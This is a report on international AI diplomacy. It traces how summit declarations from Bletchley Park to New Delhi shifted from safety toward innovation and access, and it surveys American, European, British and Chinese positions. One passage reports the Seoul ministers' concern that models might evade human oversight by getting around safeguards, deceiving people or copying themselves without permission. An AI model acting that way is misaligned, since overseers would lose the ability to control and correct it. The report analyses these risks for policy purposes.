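# AI safety, innovation and equitable access in international governance

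## What do safety, innovation and equitable access mean in AI diplomacy?

Since 2023, governments have negotiated about artificial intelligence (AI) in a growing number of forums. Three aims recur in the texts they sign: making AI safe, continuing to develop it, and spreading its benefits beyond a few countries. In May 2024, ten countries and the European Union called AI safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024). "Interrelated" leaves open whether the aims help or hinder one another. "Safety", "innovation" and "inclusivity" also each cover several things, so two governments can endorse the same sentence with different things in mind.

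### Safety and national security

AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether from accident, misuse or loss of human control. The harms range from a credit-scoring system wrongly turning down applicants from one ethnic group to a loss of control scenario. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for cases in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

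What a government means by "safety" can change quickly. In November 2023 the United Kingdom opened the world's first AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests AI models and studies their risks. The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described a remit ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. Matt Clifford, who had worked on that month's AI summit, told a committee of the UK Parliament that he thought unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. He told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, and instead listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

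Kyle said this had been the team's priority all along and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. Experts in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* saw a pivot from safety to national security. The launch announcement had explicitly mentioned bias, so the public description of the team's job did change, though the staff's daily work may not have.

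The expert literature has also narrowed. Bengio and colleagues left bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects out of the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, although they had covered them the year before. They referred readers to other assessments for the wider concerns, including the work of a new United Nations panel. This division of labour is sensible, but a government whose citizens mostly encounter AI in welfare or loan decisions may find that "safety", as specialists now use the word, no longer covers its main worry.

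Safety and national security are different aims, but they overlap. For example, both a safety tester and a defence ministry would want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A safety measure depends on what a system might do and to whom, whereas a national security restriction limits who may have a technology, in order to protect the state that imposes it. The United States' export controls on advanced chips are one such restriction. An export control is a legal limit on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. A hospital group in a restricted country cannot buy the chips, however carefully it would test its software.

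Officials often conflate safety and security. Kyle's statement moves from testing models for dangerous abilities to the need for democracies to keep their lead in AI, which is a goal about rivals. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that policymakers who equate AI leadership with national security make the case against regulation nearly irresistible, and that the security aim then works against safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues from an engineering perspective that safety must centre on human lives, the environment and critical assets, and that blurring it with security weakens the methods engineers use for both. A third, technical sense adds to the confusion, as Bengio and colleagues use "security" to mean an AI system's resilience to interference such as a cyberattack or a leak of its code.

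### Innovation, adoption and the technology behind them

Innovation is the development of new AI systems and products. Adoption is the use of existing AI by people, firms and public bodies, and diplomats also call its spread "diffusion". The Seoul ministers' statement, as published by the Australian Government, covers both in its section on innovation. That section includes research funding and intellectual property, as well as the use of AI in welfare offices, hospitals and factories. The difference matters because the same rule can slow innovation while encouraging adoption. Requiring tests of a medical chatbot, for example, may delay its launch but make hospitals more willing to buy it. A country with few AI developers will care far more about the second effect.

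The term "frontier model" recurs in these negotiations. It means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model loses the label once newer ones overtake it. Only a few companies build frontier models, and much of governments' concern about severe risks is about these models.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine its output, are public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) puts the best open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced models, depending on the ability. Developers cannot recall a model once its weights are public, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily.

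Compute means the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI. Unlike software, it is physical and expensive, so it is hard for poorer countries to acquire and comparatively easy for states to withhold.

### Four kinds of access

Equitable access is a fair chance for people and countries to use AI, adapt it, build it and take part in governing it. These distinctions draw heavily on *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023), which found that AI companies used "democratisation" to mean four things: wider use, wider participation in development, wider distribution of profits, and wider influence over decisions. The paper counts both adapting and building as development, but this report separates them because building AI takes much more money than adapting it. Distributing profits raises the question of benefit-sharing, which means giving other countries AI services,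 compute, money or know-how, with or without conditions.

A rural clinic has the access it needs to use AI when a nurse can ask a chatbot to put a doctor's instructions into plain language for a patient. The clinic needs a connection, a price it can afford and a model that handles the patient's language. Adapting a model takes more skill. A university team might download an open-weight model and train it further on local farming advice, which requires only modest hardware if the model is small enough.

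Building a model takes far more effort, but a country or community doesn't have to do it alone. The company Hugging Face coordinated the BigScience project, and the French government funded it. More than 1,000 volunteers around the world spent a year making BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Seger and colleagues cite the project to show that shared projects need organisers as well as computers.

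Access to governing is what a ministry gains when it joins a standards body and its engineers help to write the tests that products must pass. Timing counts for a good deal here. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, object to the practice of inviting countries to the sidelines of a meeting, or asking them to sign a finished text, and calling that inclusion. (By "Global Majority" they mean countries of Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have been pushed to the economic margins.)

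The four kinds also do not always go together. People who gain a say in governing AI may vote to restrict its use. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from having it, and a malicious user could use it to find new toxins. A society might reasonably license a handful of laboratories to run the tool and distribute the medicines to everyone. It is also possible for everyone to have a tool that few can do much with. The co-chairs of a UN meeting in July 2026 asked for "capacity, not access alone" for this reason in their summary, which appears in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. This is why diplomats are interested in capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, institutions and infrastructure to use and govern AI.

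### Who negotiates, and what a declaration can do

Most AI diplomacy takes place in four forums. The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, bring together governments, companies and researchers. Each summit has a different host, who has a lot of influence over the theme. The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima Process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted a set of AI principles in 2019. Non-member countries can also adhere to the principles, and Okolo and Raji list Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay among those that do.

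The United Nations is the only one of the four in which every government has a seat. In August 2025 its General Assembly adopted, without a vote, the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance. A July UN draft with the same title confined both bodies to the non-military domain, so the broadest forum leaves aside some of the questions where national security matters most. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Its outcome was a summary by the two chairs. Attendance on that scale is new. Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) cites a 2024 UN finding that only the seven G7 members were parties to all seven of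 the most important AI governance initiatives, while about a hundred states were parties to none.

Nearly everything these forums produce is non-binding. The main binding agreement is a convention on AI that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation outside these forums, opened for signature in September 2024. Mexico, Peru and three other Latin American countries helped to negotiate it, but Okolo and Raji found that no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025.

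A non-binding declaration is a voluntary commitment that no court can enforce. A government that ignores one breaks no law, and the only penalty is embarrassment. The commitment can also be very loose. The ministers at Seoul hoped to have proposals on severe-risk thresholds ready before the next summit, but their passage on sharing the benefits of AI equitably has no date or budget. A declaration among states also does not oblige the companies that decide what to build and when to release it. Chesterman gives the example of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement in which states made commitments about their own laws but only called on technology companies to respect human rights.

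Declarations can still be useful. They give later negotiators an agreed vocabulary, draw in states that would refuse a treaty, and can set up institutions that outlast the meeting. The UN panel and the Dialogue, for example, both grew out of the Compact. Chesterman notes that human rights norms developed in the twentieth century from commitments that had wide participation before they imposed strong obligations. This is a fair precedent, but those norms developed slowly, and AI companies work to a much shorter timetable.

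### How a safety measure changes access

A safety measure can affect access in one or more of four ways. The most familiar is cost, because testing, documentation and outside audits take money and staff. The expense per user is small for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but it may be a heavy burden for a start-up or for a public hospital adapting an open-weight model. A large company may also raise its prices, or stay out of a small market where compliance would cost more than it could earn.

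Some measures, such as age limits, exclude people by design. Trusted-access programmes also do this by giving selected organisations a model, or a less restricted version of it, that the public cannot use. Such measures do not always exclude everyone they are meant to. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to academics and others it approved case by case, but somebody leaked them within about a week. After that, the terms probably kept out few people except those scrupulous enough to follow them. Seger and colleagues argue that a restriction's likely effect matters more than its stated purpose.

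Safety can also widen access by raising trust. Casper and Mindermann report that uncertainty about safety is holding back adoption, and describe worries over reliability and security as leading bottlenecks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight. This is plausible, but it is the judgement of a gathering convened to promote safety research rather than a measurement. Greater trust also does not help people who have no internet connection or cannot pay.

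The fourth effect is protection for people with few defences against harm. Casper and Mindermann cite suicides among psychologically vulnerable users in which chatbots played a part, and a sharp rise in fake sexual images. They also list safety tests in many languages among the work still to do, which matters to anyone who uses a model in a language its developers barely checked. Such safeguards may not add any users, but they make the access people already have more valuable, because a chatbot that is dangerous to a particular group hardly offers that group a fair chance to use AI.

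An analyst can sort out these effects in a given case by changing only the safety measure and asking who gains or loses which kind of access. Suppose a health ministry requires medical chatbots to pass a test in the country's main languages before public clinics may use them. Clinics get a tool they can rely on, perhaps later than they wanted. Patients who speak those languages can use the chatbots more safely, while those who speak a smaller language benefit much less. A local developer with a small budget has to pay for the test and may give up building chatbots. If the ministry has the experts to write the test itself, the country also gains a little access to governing AI.

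It is hard to separate a measure's effect on access from other causes. A country without data centres or reliable electricity could not have built a frontier model before a rule took effect, so its failure to build one afterwards is not evidence against the rule. When a government introduces an export control and a testing requirement together, losses caused by the export control should not be attributed to the testing requirement. Comparing access with and without a measure also requires a realistic estimate of what would happen without it. Casper and Mindermann warn that a few high-profile incidents anywhere could create enough unease to deny everyone the benefits of a technology. If so, some safety measures preserve access that a backlash would later have removed. But nobody can observe a backlash that did not happen, so a claim of this sort needs more support than a count of who paid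 more or was turned away.

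## How did the AI summits move from safety to opportunity and impact?

Each of the four AI summits so far has ended with a declaration by governments. These texts are short and public, and officials circulated near-final drafts days before the last two summits, so changes between declarations are probably deliberate. The first declaration, from November 2023, dealt mainly with the dangers of frontier models. The fourth, from February 2026, does not contain the word "safety".

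### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government called the first summit "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It kept the meeting small, and *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cap at 100 people from 30 countries. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the summit's declaration, including both the United States and China, as well as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. New Zealand joined them in October 2024.

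The strongest passage in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is about the most capable models. The signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and admitted that nobody fully understood what these models could do. They also said that companies building unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through testing.

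The Bletchley declaration covers much more than the existential threats people often remember the meeting for. The signatories called fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias critically important. They wanted governments to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. They also wanted to bridge the digital divide, and welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity.

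The declaration had no work plan for these other aims, however. Its closing two-part agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI risks and develop national policies to deal with them. The one new form of cooperation the signatories promised to support, an "internationally inclusive" research network, was also for frontier AI safety. So governments at Bletchley accepted inclusion as a principle, and as a way of doing safety research, but planned no work on it for its own sake.

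### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea hosted the second summit six months later, with Britain as co-chair. The hosts wanted to put innovation and inclusivity beside safety, and ministers then looked for "actionable items" under each of the three. The leaders of ten wealthy countries and the EU signed a declaration that called the aims "interrelated goals". Ministers from 27 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed a longer statement with the EU. China signed neither text, though *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that the country did not rule out taking part again.

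The ministers were far more specific about danger than the Bletchley signatories had been. In the text published by the Australian Government, they identified two kinds of severe risk. A model might help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might "evade human oversight", for instance by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The Bletchley signatories had mentioned the second risk only as "issues of control". The ministers also planned to work out at what point such risks become severe, a task that passed to the next host.

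The ministers also added detail on innovation and inclusivity, widening the agenda without reducing its coverage of safety. Under innovation, they promised to make AI resources easier to get for small firms, start-ups, universities and individuals. Under inclusivity, they supported joint research and training with developing countries. The aims overlapped in places. In the section on safety, for example, the ministers recognised that test methods need to take account of different languages and cultures. In an annex to their own declaration, the leaders described the science of AI safety as a route to sharing the benefits of AI equitably around the world.

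### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and invited far more people. CSIS counts more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. CSIS describes President Emmanuel Macron's message as one of optimism and opportunity, with investment in French AI as an important goal. Trust, safety and security shared one of five workstreams, and the other four covered public goods, jobs, culture and global governance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) took this list as a clear sign that France was emphasising access and benefit-sharing.

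The first of six priorities in the statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), is making AI accessible to reduce digital divides. The second is that AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Innovation comes third, and the signatories tied it to avoiding market concentration, a concern absent from the Bletchley text. They also stressed the need to help developing countries build their own AI capacity, which goes further than helping them use other countries' products.

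In a short paragraph on safety near the end, the signatories accepted that the economic and social benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", and praised Bletchley and Seoul as essential to international cooperation on AI safety. For the future, they promised only to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information and working on transparency. Biological weapons, loss of human oversight and the thresholds planned at Seoul do not appear.

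CSIS wrote that the concept of AI safety "seems to have disappeared from the official summit documents", which is a little too strong given the summit statement's paragraph on safety. That paragraph was already in the draft of 7 February in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), so it was not a last-minute concession to critics. More than 90 experts had also written the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) for the summit, and its foreword includes the line "safety brings trust!" But CSIS found that discussion of safety took place mostly at side events, among people who were already concerned about it.

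The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. Later counts vary; HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. China signed this time. Six of the 28 Bletchley countries are missing from the Canadian list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only the British and American refusals attracted much attention.

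Britain said it agreed with much of the text. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Britain objected because the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". The science minister, Lord Vallance, gave Parliament the same two reasons later that month in a written answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* quotes a spokesman for the prime minister, who added that the text "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security". The spokesman denied that Britain was following Washington. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

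Britain's complaint about national security has some basis. A footnote in the Council's draft confined the statement to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits, and the signatories left out even the weapons risks that British ministers had helped to describe in Seoul. Still, many observers were unconvinced. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, attributes the refusal to alignment with the United States and a long-standing British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Their explanation became more plausible a year later, when Britain signed a declaration in New Delhi with even less on governance or national security. British ministers may also simply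 have found a text with fewer promises easier to accept.

Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate explanation. CSIS cites reports that American officials disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that growth should take priority over safety, but the statement contained no demanding safety commitments for his government to reject.

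### New Delhi, February 2026

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised it around three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "chakras", or working groups, on subjects such as skills, science and the sharing of AI resources. It was the first summit in the series hosted by a Global South country (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). It was also open to the public. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at 300,000 and quotes an Indian official who described the openness as a deliberate effort to democratise the event.

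The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) begins with access. Its signatories declared that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits. They called affordable connectivity a prerequisite and wanted all countries to be able to "develop, adopt and deploy" AI. On innovation, they saw unprecedented potential in wide adoption and gave qualified support to open-source applications.

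The section of the declaration closest to safety is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, the signatories called secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust". They also recognised the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". The words "safety", "safe", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in the declaration.

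"Secure" is not an adequate substitute for "safe". A chatbot could be secure against every attack and still encourage a suicidal user or give dangerous medical advice. "Trustworthy" covers more of these harms, but the signatories did not define it.

Governments' language on AI risk softened between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits. At Bletchley, they found it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the "potential risks" and of what to do about them. In New Delhi, they noted that it "remains important" to deepen their understanding of the "potential security aspects", but the sentence no longer mentioned action.

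The signatory count was 88 in the first reports, which Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and two international organisations. The final official list has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency. The United States, China, Russia, Iran, Ukraine and Israel all signed. So did twelve African countries, compared with three at Bletchley, but Nigeria and South Africa, which had signed in Paris, did not.

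India delayed the declaration by a day to gather more signatories. "We are just trying to maximize the number," said the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* reports that he already had more than 70 and hoped to pass 80.

### What word counts can show

The table compares the main declarations. The counts cover the body of each text, without its title or list of signatories. For Seoul, they cover only the leaders' declaration, although the entries on risk, innovation and access draw on the ministers' statement.

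| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | 28 countries, EU; New Zealand later | Leaders: 10 countries, EU. Ministers: 27 countries, EU | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | 90 countries, EU, IFAD |
| **Gravest risk named** | Catastrophic harm from the most capable models | Chemical and biological weapons; AI evading human oversight | Harm to the integrity of information | None |
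| **Innovation** | Proportionate, "pro-innovation" regulation | Resources for small firms and researchers | Innovation without market concentration | Wide adoption; industry-led measures |
| **Access** | Capacity-building, digital divide | Equitable sharing of benefits; joint research | Accessibility as first priority | Affordable resources for all countries |
| **"Safety"** | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| **"Inclusive" or "inclusivity"** | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
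| **"Voluntary"** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The steady decline in the "safety" row is misleading. The count fell from 12 to 8 at the summit where ministers described severe risks most precisely. The Bletchley text is also the longest of the four, so any word is likely to appear more often in it. In the Paris text, two of the four uses of "safety" are in the sentence that praises the earlier summits.

The count for "inclusive" also falls to zero in the New Delhi declaration, but its signatories still showed interest in sharing AI by writing about affordability, access and "democratizing" resources. A missing word therefore doesn't prove that governments dropped the idea behind it. Safety is different because no equivalent content replaced the word. The declaration mentions no specific harm that AI might do to anyone, apart from its demands on energy and natural resources.

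Word counts are most useful as evidence of what governments were willing to sign. Leaving "safe", "safety" and "risk" out of several hundred words about AI was almost certainly deliberate, as was using "voluntary" ten times. The counts cannot show who asked for either choice, or what governments were doing outside the summits, where some were still testing models.

### Was safety displaced, or did the agenda widen?

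Critics of the later summits believe that governments pushed safety aside in favour of commerce. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had urged countries not to sign the Paris statement because it found the text vague and unambitious. A year later, its policy director, Mark Brakel, told Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, that people in the corridors had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that these did not reach the official outcome. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, also describes a continued official shift away from frontier AI, even as company executives talked about reaching human-level AI soon.

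Some critics had concerns other than extreme risks. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, dismissed the New Delhi declaration as "another round of generic voluntary promises". In Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026), she took the American signature as a sign that the industry approved of the agenda and that the agenda would not meaningfully protect the public.

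Defenders of the shift say the summits began with a narrow agenda and outgrew it. The Carnegie Endowment writes that the conversation "progressively broadened" to include questions the earlier summits had not prioritized. Brookings says the change reflects a widespread desire to take part in AI and a fear of being shut out by cost, regulation or systems that do not suit local needs. Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the Paris summit's move from the "rhetoric" of existential threats towards human rights, inclusion and work, but still judged the summit a failure of democratic cooperation. ISAS, a research institute in Singapore, thought the New Delhi discussions had tried to integrate safety with development.

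The AI summits first added new subjects alongside safety, then dropped safety from their texts. In Seoul, the ministers added whole sections on innovation and inclusivity and made the section on safety more detailed than anything at Bletchley. The Paris text left out severe risks, and the New Delhi text also left out general references to safety. Lack of space does not explain these omissions, because the later summits had more participants and working groups than the earlier ones.

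A more pragmatic defence is that hosts had to soften the language on safety to win more signatures. The number of signatories rose from 28 countries to 90, but much of that increase must be due to the guest list, because countries that Britain did not invite could not have signed at Bletchley. There is also little sign that strong language deterred governments. Of the 28 countries that accepted the warning about catastrophic harm in 2023, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also signed in New Delhi. And in early 2024, as the leaders in Seoul noted, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution with "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in its title.

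The United States is the most likely exception, since its government changed after Seoul and the new one refused to sign in Paris. The New Delhi text would have suited it well. It omits "safety" and four terms that appeared in the Paris statement: "inclusive", "diversity", "sustainable" and "human rights". These omissions match the objections American officials reportedly had to the Paris statement. The signatories also repeated that every initiative was voluntary. The United States signed even though Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, rejected global governance of AI during the summit.

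*European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (European Commission, 2026) lists strengthening global AI governance among the EU's reasons for endorsing the same text. Since both sides could support the declaration for opposite reasons, it cannot have committed either of them to much.

It is unclear whether India removed the word "safety" to please Washington. The draft of 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already lacks the word and is almost identical to the final version. This rules out a late bargain during the extra day that India spent collecting names. But the draft is marked as revised, so governments may have argued over the wording earlier. Or Indian officials may never have wanted the word, because they had organised the summit around development from the start.

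The evidence fits an agenda that widened up to and including the Seoul summit, then pushed safety aside. The New Delhi text probably won wide support more because it required little of anyone than because it covered more subjects. The change did help the cause of access, since governments now treat affordability and the ability to build AI as central matters for a summit. But they could have done this without dropping severe risks, as the ministers in Seoul had shown.

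Safety lost its place in the declarations, but international work on it continued. Under the heading "AI safety abides", Brookings points to the second International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio presented in New Delhi, to panels there on testing, and to the network of national safety institutes, which still meets. Specialists may well do better technical work away from publicity, but this arrangement has a drawback for equitable access, because a country with no safety institute has less influence among testing bodies than at a summit. If governments discuss severe risks mainly in those specialist settings, many of the countries that New Delhi brought in will have little say on them.

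### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two official priorities are to use AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all" and to foster its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The word "safe" has returned to a host's stated aims, but here it describes how people use AI, whereas Britain's aim in 2023 was the safe development of frontier models. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, presented innovation and responsibility as complementary when he announced the summit in July, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026).

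Switzerland is planning a modest summit. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or political results. Rösti's department leads the preparations, and Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, coordinates them as the government's delegate. Switzerland mainly wants to invite ministers responsible for AI rather than heads of state, because Rösti expects this to make the discussions more concrete.

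In September Rösti told a technology forum in Bern that the goal was a joint declaration, which governments would develop further a year later. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit. At the same forum Rösti said the government wanted to make Switzerland attractive to AI companies and make progress in international cooperation, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026). He favoured some regulation, but as little as possible.

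Since then the Swiss parliament has pushed for more attention to safety. Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA* reports that on 2 October members from every group in the National Council, the lower house, asked the government to put extreme risks at the centre of the summit and seek verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent. In its first response to this push, in mid-November, the government opposed a separate motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though it partly shared the motion's aim, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

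Less than a week later, on 19 November, the government agreed to accept the cross-party motions. These would instruct it to work in Geneva towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, and to support an international network for shared safety standards, independent evaluation and verification. cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* notes that the government gave no reasons for accepting. The decision then passed to the National Council.

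Gerhard Andrey, a Green member behind the initiative, wrote in Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* on 25 November that the government had hesitated at first but had since become more ambitious. He wants Geneva to become the place where countries negotiate rules for the largest AI risks, as Basel has been for banking. He also proposes that Switzerland's national cybersecurity test institute become an independent examiner of AI models. That would be a much more demanding agenda than New Delhi's. If the motions pass, Switzerland will go into the summit with instructions to seek minimum standards, although its minister said in September that companies should set most of the standards themselves.

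## Why do governments rank the three aims differently?

Every government in these negotiations claims to support safety, innovation and access, but they disagree about which is most at risk of neglect. Their answers tend to depend on their country's place in the AI industry. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, cite the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. A government with frontier AI companies at home has reason to worry about slowing them down, while a government with none is more likely to worry about what its people will be able to buy and on whose terms. Self-interest doesn't make these positions wrong, and outsiders can examine the claims behind each one.

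### The American case against a focus on safety

Vice President JD Vance introduced the current American position in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that conferences on new technology are often too risk-averse (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, The Spectator). He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple a fast-growing industry (*JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, Los Angeles Times, 2025).

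Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a fuller argument in New Delhi a year later. He said that AI does good only when people use it, and that adoption is now the bottleneck. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" weakens competition, "entrenches incumbents, and isolates developing countries" from the AI economy. He argued that international bodies worsen these problems by centralising control over a technology that rulers could abuse. He concluded that countries should make their own rules, buy the best technology available and adapt it to their needs.

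Much of that technology would be American. Kratsios pointed out that more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. He also announced financing for developing countries that import American AI, and technical volunteers to help them use it.

His claim about incumbents is plausible, since compliance costs weigh most on small firms. He offered much less support for his claim about developing countries. To explain why they were falling behind, he named two extra barriers, a lack of finance and technical skill, neither of which is a safety rule. His one concrete example of exclusion was the previous administration's "diffusion framework", which he said had prevented AI exports and put partners such as India in a second tier. But the framework was an export control, so it is evidence about national security restrictions rather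 than safety requirements.

Kratsios also accepted more regulation than his attack suggests. He said the two main limits on AI adoption in the United States were uncertainty about future rules and a lack of trust, and that frameworks to safeguard the public interest were necessary to earn that trust. He wanted national legislation to protect children, workers and intellectual property. He therefore objects to rules against harms he considers speculative and to rules written abroad.

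### Trust and security in Europe

The European Union starts from a similar view of adoption but reaches a very different conclusion. In its written statement to the UN Dialogue in July 2026, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the EU said there would be no innovation without adoption, and "no adoption without trust in the technology". It presented its own law as creating that trust by setting the same rules across the single market and intervening only where risks are too high. The EU added that industry itself was asking for trust.

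The weak step in this argument is the claim that rules lead to trust. People may trust a product because it works well or because their colleagues use it, and they may distrust one that a regulator has approved. Tanner and colleagues also report that the EU has decided to delay the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, which suggests that it sees drawbacks as well as benefits in its rules.

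Even if the argument holds in Europe, it may not hold elsewhere. EU standards tend to spread to other countries, a pattern scholars call the Brussels Effect. Okolo and Raji cite critics who think this serves poorer countries badly, since their economies and social norms differ and their regulators may be unable to enforce such laws. Unenforced rules are unlikely to make people more confident in chatbots.

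The EU has few frontier developers but a large market, so rules are one of its main sources of influence. It is also trying to become a bigger AI producer, and in its statement it promised "AI gigafactories" and a sovereign AI ecosystem.

Britain's argument is more about security than commerce. When Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute, he emphasised dangers such as fraud and cyberattacks, all of which involve people deliberately using AI to do harm. If these are the main dangers, much of the work belongs with officials who have access to secret intelligence, and they will naturally share their findings with close allies first. This may help explain why Britain complained in Paris that the text neglected national security, then signed a vaguer one in New Delhi. A government that does its serious safety work with a few trusted partners loses little from a weak declaration by 90 countries.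 Countries outside that group do lose something, because their citizens face the same fraud and cyberattacks.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the Geneva meeting that Germany would establish a national AI safety and security institute to evaluate advanced systems. He said developers must build in safety and security from the start, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the session.

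### China and India

China also argues for capacity-building on safety grounds. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, gives a detailed version of this argument. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a group that included researchers from Chinese state institutions and companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The paper is not a government document, but it summarises official Chinese initiatives and presents them favourably.

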